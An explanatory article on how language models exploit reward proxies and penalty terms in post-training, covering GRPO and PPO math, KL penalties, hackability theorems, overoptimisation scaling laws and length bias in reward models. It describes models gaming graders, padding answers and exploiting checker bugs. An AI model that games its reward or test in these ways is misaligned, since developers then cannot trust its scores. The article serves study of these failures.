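# How optimised language models exploit penalty terms and training proxies

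## Penalties and proxies in language-model training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict existing text, and after this stage it continues documents more readily than it answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

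Developers call those later stages post-training. In one part, they show the model good responses to imitate, and in another, called reinforcement learning, they score responses the model writes itself. Lambert explains that imitation works token by token, whereas training on human preferences works on the whole response and shows the model which responses are better and which to avoid.

The training score usually includes penalties for repetition, length, and drifting from an earlier version of the model. Each penalty is based on a computable measure that stands in for something the developers care about. Training often lowers the measure without addressing the developers' concern.

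### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round of training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. A grader, which may be a short program that checks answers or another neural network, scores each response. The training algorithm compares the score with a baseline to get the response's advantage, then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues set out this loop in roughly its present form in the OpenAI paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and ran it for two million responses.

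Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), gives the advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the policy attempts an arithmetic problem four times and gets it right once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four were right, every score would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

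The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which is typically as large as the policy. GRPO omits the critic, which saves memory and compute. Both algorithms restrain each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) clips the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the incentive to make a good output more likely disappears once its probability has risen by 20%. Because the clip applies afresh in every round, it slows the policy's change but does not limit the total change over many rounds.

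Neither algorithm records why a response scored well, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess with the same score have the same advantage.

### The reward and its penalties

With penalties included, the quantity that training maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − Σ_k λ_k P_k(x, y)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and *r* is the grader's main score. Each *P_k* measures one unwanted property of the response, and its weight *λ_k* sets how much that property lowers the total reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a length penalty subtracts 0.001 per token, the penalty for a thousand tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. Someone has to choose each weight, and the right value is seldom obvious.

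Ziegler and colleagues used a single penalty of this kind:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The symbol π stands for the policy and ρ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the penalty is 2.3β, since the natural logarithm of ten is 2.3. Averaged over the policy's responses, the term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why most people call it the KL penalty. The researchers intended it to preserve variety, keep the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores were meaningful, and keep the writing coherent and on topic.

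Other rewards combine several terms. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), for example, subtracts 0.3 for reasoning in circles and 0.5 for a missing answer box, with a floor at zero. Many rewards also contain bonuses, and a bonus is equivalent to a penalty for not earning it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds an accuracy reward and, with equal weight, a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Adding a point for the tags and subtracting a point for their absence differ only by a constant, and GRPO removes constants when it subtracts the group mean. Some penalties are applied outside *R*. The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* subtracts the KL term separately, alongside the clipped advantage.

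### Why developers use proxies

The main score and the penalties are proxies, computable scores that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly, which is something like a true, useful and readable answer. Developers use proxies partly because human judgments are expensive. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human comparisons for a task, far too few to judge two million responses, so they trained a reward model on the comparisons to score the responses. Another reason is that people disagree about which text is best. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

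What a proxy leaves out depends on where its scores come from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the main kinds of grader. A reward model trained on human preferences reduces many context-dependent judgements to one number, and it tends to reward surface features, such as an authoritative tone, that won approval from labellers. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into its scores. A program such as a unit test or a mathematics checker is exact but covers only what it checks, so a fabricated derivation that ends in the right number passes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's team kept neural reward models out of R1's training on reasoning tasks because they had found such models prone to exploitation in large-scale training. Rule-based checks avoid that weakness but still miss errors outside what they test.

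In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The corresponding failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which training moves the policy towards responses that raise the proxy but do worse on the true objective. The individual behaviours are called exploits. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed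 other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

The game's scoring worked as its makers had written it. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn, and points out that such rewards can change which policy is best. The exception is potential-based shaping, which adds reward for progress and subtracts the same amount for going back, so a full circle earns nothing. Penalty terms can likewise change which response scores highest.

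Language models also exploit proxies, though less spectacularly. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a preference reward model alone. The reward model's score kept rising, while results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Guerreiro responded by adding penalties during training. A second language model reads the responses and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward model appears to favour. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's rewards came from programs, not from a model of human taste, so the pattern does not depend on a learned grader. In both cases the reward curve alone suggested success,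 and only a held-out measure, a test of the goal that training does not optimise, revealed the decline.

It is not always clear whether a behaviour is an exploit. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Human labellers still preferred them to summaries written by people in 96% and 84% of cases. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries accurate: 26 of 30 and 29 of 30 passed a check for unsupported statements, against 6 of 30 on each task for the model before training. The copying therefore suited a developer who wanted accurate summaries, but it would be an exploit if the developer wanted the source condensed in new words.

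### Exploits, over-strong penalties and bugs

A model trained with penalties can write badly for several reasons, each needing a different fix. Reward hacking is only one of them, though people tend to blame it.

A model exploits a penalty when it lowers the penalty without serving the goal behind it. For example, if a program penalises word count by counting spaces, the model could lower the penalty by joining words with hyphens, which leaves the reader with just as much to read. Raising the penalty's weight would only strengthen the incentive to use hyphens, so the developers have to change what the penalty measures.

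An over-strong penalty works as designed and costs too much quality. The KL penalty shows the trade-off cleanly, because the best possible policy for a given β has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their own results:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every response, and the best policy is essentially the reference model. The text reads naturally, but the model has learned almost nothing about the task. As β shrinks, the reward counts for more and naturalness for less. With the penalty removed, the researchers' model produced continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". A sensible weight lies between these extremes. A developer who has set β too high needs to lower it, since the model is failing to learn because of the weight, not because it is exploiting a loophole.

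A plain bug makes code compute something its programmers did not intend. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced obvious gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the worst-rated content while keeping its English fluent. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

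In that case the whole reward favoured the wrong behaviour, so the policy did not have to exploit a loophole. Smaller bugs can have no effect for a long time. Suppose an answer checker accepts any response that contains the correct number. The scores are right as long as the policy gives one answer per response. Then a sampled response happens to list five candidate numbers, including the correct one, and is marked correct. Its advantage is positive, so training makes such lists more common, and the policy now exploits the bug. If the checker is corrected at that stage, the policy keeps listing candidates until further training removes the habit.

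### Penalties in training and penalties in sampling

Some penalties are applied when a finished model is run and are not part of the reward. Before sampling each token, the software running the model can lower the probability of certain tokens, such as those already in the text. This changes the output but not the model's parameters, so the old behaviour returns when the penalty is removed.

Ziegler and colleagues enforced the same rule in both ways. They wanted short continuations to end at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. When sampling texts for human labellers, they used rejection sampling, discarding any continuation without a full stop in that window and drawing another. The policy learned nothing from the discarded continuations. During reinforcement learning, they instead gave such continuations a fixed reward of −1. They had scaled the reward model so that the original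 model's texts averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which made −1 a clearly bad result, so training encouraged the policy to produce the full stop itself.

A policy can learn to exploit a penalty only if the penalty is part of the training reward, because only then does finding an easy way to satisfy it increase the policy's reward. A sampling penalty can still spoil a text, for example by forcing a synonym where a name should be repeated, but whoever runs the model can fix this by changing the setting. A habit learned from a training penalty is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains wherever the model is used.

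### Four questions for any penalty

Developers can examine a penalty before they spend any computing time on it, by asking:

1. What does it measure, exactly as the code computes it?
2. What is it for?
3. Which cheap change to a response lowers it?
4. What does that change cost the user?

The full-stop rule gives a continuation a fixed score of −1 if no full stop occurs among nine token positions. It is there to help labellers, who can compare whole sentences more easily than fragments. The easiest way for a model to satisfy the rule is to put a full stop inside the window, whether or not the sentence is finished, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is only a crude approximation to the end of a sentence. Because the −1 replaces the reward model's score, a continuation that would have scored −2 does better by leaving the full stop out.

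A sentence cut short in a 24-token continuation is a small nuisance to a paid labeller, and the researchers reasonably judged the rule good enough for that purpose. Under the same rule, a user who needs the last step of a set of instructions could lose it.

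## Why training finds the cheap way to satisfy a penalty

Adding a full stop takes one token, whereas planning a sentence that ends in the right place takes about twenty. Training raises the probability of responses that the policy already writes and that score above average. It has no built-in preference for easy changes, but it tends to reinforce them because the policy already makes some of them by chance.

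### One update with three possible responses

Suppose a policy can respond to a hard question only by repeating a filler phrase, writing filler in varied wording, or solving the problem. The grader gives 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else, and a repetition penalty subtracts 0.5 for repeated filler. At the start of training, the policy writes repeated filler 69% of the time, varied filler 30% and a solution 1%.

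A softmax policy holds one number per response, called a logit and written θ, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

The average reward is r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j. A small rise in θ_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

∂r̄/∂θ_i = p_i (r_i − r̄)

Gradient ascent therefore changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. Here the average reward is 0.69 × (−0.5) + 0.30 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = −0.335.

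| Response | p | r | r − r̄ | p(r − r̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated filler | 0.69 | −0.5 | −0.165 | −0.114 |
| Reworded filler | 0.30 | 0 | +0.335 | +0.101 |
| Real solution | 0.01 | 1 | +1.335 | +0.013 |

The solution has four times the advantage of the reworded filler, but the policy writes the reworded filler thirty times as often, so the reworded filler's logit rises about 7.5 times as fast. The gap in probability is even wider, and for a small step the reworded filler gains nearly 99% of the probability that repeated filler loses.

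Reworded filler gets zero reward from the grader. Its advantage is positive only because the penalised responses bring the average reward below zero, and a heavier penalty lowers that average further. If the penalty were 1 instead of 0.5, the average would be −0.68 and the filler's logit would rise 12 times as fast as the solution's.

Each update adds the last column, recalculated every time, to the logits. After 20 updates, the policy writes repeated filler 8% of the time, reworded filler 91% and a solution 0.85%. The average reward has risen from −0.335 to −0.03, but the policy solves the problem less often than it did at the start. The solution's logit rose at every step, but by less than the reworded filler's.

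The trend later reverses. As repeated filler disappears, the average reward rises above zero and reworded filler becomes a below-average response. The solution's probability falls to a low of about 0.7% and then recovers. The solution becomes the most likely response after more than 150 updates. A developer who stopped at update 20 and checked only for repetition would think the penalty had worked.

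Training has a different effect on a policy that often solves the problem from the start. If the probabilities are 0.40 for repeated filler, 0.30 for reworded filler and 0.30 for the solution, the average reward is +0.10, and the logits change by −0.24, −0.03 and +0.27 respectively. When reworded filler starts at 30%, the solution's logit rises faster than reworded filler's if the solution starts above about 6%. If the solution starts above about 23%, reworded filler's logit falls. A penalty that leads the policy to reword filler on a hard problem can therefore be harmless on an easy one.

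In a real language model, responses share parameters instead of each having its own logit, so making one more likely also makes similar ones more likely. Training also estimates the gradient from samples, which makes rare responses easier to lose than in the exact calculation. If the policy writes a solution 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no solution. In those groups, the reward differs only between the two kinds of filler.

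### How GRPO can cancel a penalty's weight

Under GRPO, lowering the weight of a penalty sometimes has no effect, because the algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A common length penalty, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Think Dense, Not Long*, gives a correct answer of L tokens a reward of 1 − γL and a wrong answer 0. Take four correct answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. Their average length is 500 and the standard deviation of their lengths is 223.6, so the average reward is 1 − 500γ and the standard deviation of the rewards is 223.6γ. The advantage of an answer is then

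A = γ(500 − L) / (223.6γ) = (500 − L) / 223.6

The weight γ has dropped out. The four advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether γ is 0.001 or a hundred times smaller. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only when the spread of rewards is about as small as the constant.)

If the 800-token answer is wrong, the weight matters again:

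| Answer | All four correct, any γ | 800-token answer wrong, γ = 0.001 | 800-token answer wrong, γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | +1.34 | +1.18 | +0.63 |
| 400 tokens | +0.45 | +0.51 | +0.58 |
| 600 tokens | −0.45 | −0.17 | +0.53 |
| 800 tokens | −1.34 | −1.52 | −1.73 |

In the mixed group, the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the spread in reward, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in length far less than it does when every answer is correct. With γ at 0.0001, an extra 200 tokens lower a correct answer's advantage by 0.05 in the mixed group and by 0.89 in the all-correct group.

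With γ at 0.001, the correct 600-token answer has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Peng and colleagues trace this to the baseline. If n of G responses are correct and their average length is L̄, the advantage of a correct answer before division is

(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)L̄)

The three correct answers average 400 tokens, but the formula uses three-quarters of that, 300 tokens, as its baseline. The 600-token answer therefore scores 0.25 − 0.001 × 300 = −0.05. With the true average as the baseline, it would score +0.05. The choice of baseline affects whether the longer answer scores above or below zero, but not the difference in score between two correct answers.

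When only one answer in four is correct, the weight cancels again. The correct answer gets +1.73 at any length if its reward is positive. If it is so long that the penalty exceeds 1, its reward becomes negative and it gets −1.73.

The penalty's real strength therefore depends on how many answers in a group are correct, and it is greatest when they all are. As the policy improves, more groups reach that state, so the pressure to shorten grows during the run even though γ is fixed. With the plain penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by Peng and colleagues cut its answers to the grade-school problems of the GSM8K benchmark from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On the much harder AIME 2025 competition problems, its answers shortened only from 12,158 tokens to 10,160. These results suggest that the plain penalty is too harsh on easy problems, although Peng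 and colleagues argue that a fixed weight is often too lenient on them. The pattern fits the cancellation, but the researchers trained only on competition problems and did not test the division separately.

The effect is not limited to length. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards inflates even tiny reward differences to a size of about one, which amplifies noise when a reward model scores several responses almost alike. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses in a group, only the sign of the difference survives, so a small difference affects the policy as much as a large one.

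The simplest remedy for a badly scaled length penalty is to leave out the division. Dr. GRPO does this and, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), also drops the adjustment for response length and the KL penalty. Experimental results differ on how much the division matters, and much of the variation is due to the type of reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dropping both the division and the length adjustment gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two random seeds, against 0.526 for the standard method, a difference no larger than the one between seeds.

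When rewards are only 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation cannot change which responses training favours. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G for k correct answers out of G. Dividing by it scales every response's advantage in the group by the same factor, which *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates is about three when one answer in eight is correct. Some prompts then count for more than others, but within each group training still favours right answers over wrong ones in the same ratio.

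Graded rewards are more vulnerable because developers choose their sizes for a reason. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events with proper scoring rules, which give the highest average score for reporting one's true probability. With the division in place, the model's forecasts became too extreme and its scores steadily worsened, although it picked the right outcome about as often as before. A reward with several weighted penalties has the same weakness, because the division alters the sizes that set the developer's chosen trade-off.

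### What makes a proxy hackable

In the three-response example the average reward rose while the policy solved fewer problems. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of proxies that allow this. Write J_1(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J_2(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

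J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

Moving from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A pair that ties on either reward does not count.

Whether a proxy counts as hackable under this definition depends heavily on which policies are in the set. Suppose a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy is unhackable if it assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but only if its value never outweighs the value of what the reward still includes.

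Suppose the true reward is 1 for a solution and 0 for both repeated and reworded filler. Among the three policies that always give the same response, the penalised reward is unhackable, because it breaks the tie between the fillers without reversing any ranking. But a language model samples its responses, and the penalised reward can reverse the ranking of policies that mix them. A policy that writes a solution half the time and repeated filler the other half has a true reward of 0.5 and a penalised reward of 0.25. A policy that writes a solution 30% of the time and reworded filler otherwise scores 0.3 on both, so the penalised reward ranks it higher even though it is worse. Training passed through such a pair of policies between the start and update 20.

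Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all small variations on it. If a pair of rewards is unhackable on such a set, either the two rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

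Their Theorem 2 states that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some proxy ranks the policies differently, is not constant and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem needs an extra condition. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. Two policies never meet this condition, since any two points lie on a line. A proxy can only rank two policies correctly, tie them or reverse them, so it cannot be partly informative.

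Theorem 2 establishes only that some unhackable proxy exists when the number of policies is finite. Strictly speaking, any real model meets this condition, because a computer stores parameters with limited precision. But the developer's proxy may still be hackable, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find one that isn't. For example, the robot has just eight possible cleaning plans, and the attic-only reward is hackable among them.

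Training will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy. The definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that no training run would come near. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even though a proxy for dishwashing would undervalue doing so.

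Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan give a more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). If a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the three-response policy is hacking at update 20, when its solution rate is below the original 1%, and has stopped by update 200. Comparison with the starting model is the more useful test for a developer deciding whether to release a checkpoint.

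### Measuring overoptimisation

These definitions don't specify how far a policy can be optimised before the true reward falls. To study this without paying people to judge new responses throughout training, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score as they did so.

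They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters alone; it draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

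The coefficient α sets how quickly the score rises early, and β sets how strongly it bends down. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxy models had smaller β, so the score could rise further before falling.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The curve for reinforcement learning is only an empirical fit and cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score, so a KL limit that suits one method does not transfer to the other.

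Gao and colleagues calculated that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for luck. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the proxy's gain is real. Such noise shrinks the gain in true reward but never turns it into a loss, though heavy-tailed noise can behave worse. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn in the score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from, where its scores no longer track quality. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers tended to win may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

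The second finding is that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The researchers tested only two sizes and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. The gold model was also only a stand-in for human judgement, so the researchers could not detect its errors about what people want, including any it shared with the proxies.

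Later work has confirmed the rise and fall and added an explanation of where the limit lies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that other researchers found the same inverted U in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models reduces the damage. Their own contribution concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows as

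√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. While K is the smaller quantity, the gain follows the square root of the divergence, as in the 2022 curves. Beyond roughly log M, the data contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors.

The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80% for a curve that grows with the square root of M. A plain log M curve fitted that proxy almost equally well, and the predicted curve was clearly better only for the larger proxies. Increasing the data 500-fold over the tested range raised √log M by only 40%, so collecting more comparisons is a slow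 way to make stronger optimisation safe. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so that part of the 2022 result has not yet been tested in the same way.

### When the cheap exploit does not win

Wang and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". The bottleneck is the grader's single score, and they argue that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards behaviour the grader misjudges, because high scores are easier to get there. This explains why exploits are common, but "inevitable" is too strong. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Whether a given exploit takes over depends on how often the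 starting model produces it, how its reward compares with the alternatives and how long training lasts.

A policy cannot learn from a response it never samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* trained models to produce one exact film quotation, rewarding only success. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned the task. A smaller model that initially produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned. The two models differed in other ways, but the researchers also changed the starting probability directly. When they taught models the quotation beforehand, the models learned quickly, and when they suppressed it, the models did not learn at all. An exploit that needs an equally unlikely response should be just as hard to find.

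That protection weakens when the reward gives partial credit. The same researchers found that a dense and accurate reward, such as one based on how many edits separate the response from the quotation, can teach a policy to do something it almost never did before. Many penalties are also dense. Each token removed slightly lowers a length penalty, and each repeated phrase removed lowers a repetition penalty, so a policy can reach an extreme exploit through a series of small improvements. The reward for correctness often comes only at the end. When the two are combined, the policy is rewarded for each step towards satisfying the penalty but has to find the solution by chance.

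Even a common exploit spreads only if it scores above average. Suppose the penalty in the three-response example also caught reworded filler, giving it a reward of −0.5. The average reward would be −0.485, both fillers would fall below it, and only the solution's logit would rise, even though the solution is rare. Raising the reward for a solution from 1 to 10 instead would also help, since the solution's logit would then rise by 0.102 and the reworded filler's by 0.074. Repairing what the penalty measures is safer, because a bigger reward for solutions also increases the reward for anything that fools the answer checker.

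How long to train depends on which response has the highest reward. In the three-response example, the solution does, so training eventually favours it over the filler, and stopping early preserves the exploit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model rated the responses with the highest proxy scores poorly, so the exploit appeared late in training and stopping early avoided it. The proxy reward rises in both cases, so the developer needs a held-out measure to tell them apart.

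The late recovery in the three-response example also depends on exact gradients. When the solution is least likely, it would appear in only about 6% of groups of eight responses. A real run might not sample it for many updates, while the reworded filler becomes more common. Once every response in a group is reworded filler, the group provides no training signal.

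## Rewards that favour longer answers

Developers usually add a length penalty to offset an unintended reward for length. That reward can come from preference data in which longer answers win more often, from a metric that gives credit for extra words, or from a loss formula that penalises each token of a long response less. A length penalty counteracts these causes without removing them, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

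### Preference data and the reward models trained on it

By 2023, several research groups had noticed that language models wrote longer answers after training on human preferences, and most had attributed this to PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. Stack uses technical questions from StackExchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the better one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being told to be unhelpful.

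| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

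To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO training within each bin. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82, but the gain within bins was only 0.02, or about 2% of the total. Such estimates are rough for WebGPT and Stack, because answers from before and after training overlapped little in length. In runs with a stronger KL penalty, the within-bin share was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the maximum length, which left less to gain from writing more.

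The last row of the table comes from a run in which the reward model played no part. Singhal and colleagues replaced it with

R(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, whatever its content. A panel of language models that imitates human judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model about as often as it preferred the policies trained on real preferences.

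Two controls count against explaining that result by the panel's preference for long text alone. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, even though the answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those of the length-trained policy. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run also lowered its win rates, to 53%, 58% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. If that is right, part of the improvement was real, but the learned reward models had contributed little to it beyond encouraging longer answers.

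Even a slight preference for longer answers in the training data can produce a strong length bias in the policy. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which an answer that scores d points higher than its rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). Longer answers win 55.7% of the time in the WebGPT data, so a reward model that learned only this pattern would score them just 0.23 points higher. But a policy can gain those points on every question by lengthening its answers, and little else in the scores was as easy to learn. Across eight answers to the same question, the WebGPT reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, while the model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that its predictions remained uncertain for most training examples. Its confident predictions tended to be on examples where the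 longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly cases where it scored the longer answer higher but the shorter one had won.

Balancing the data removed the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the policy trained on balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. Adding a length penalty to the reward during PPO worked less well. On WebGPT and Stack the reward did not rise, and on RLCD answers shortened from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with the standard policy.

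Researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their method, *ODIN* (2024), gives the model two outputs, or heads, that share the same internal representation of the answer. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The model learns to predict human choices from the sum r_Q + r_L, while an extra loss shapes the two heads:

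|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

Minimising this pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. A further term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. After training the reward model, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

With 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, the quality head's correlation with length came to −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Splitting the test pairs by length gives a less tidy picture:

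| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

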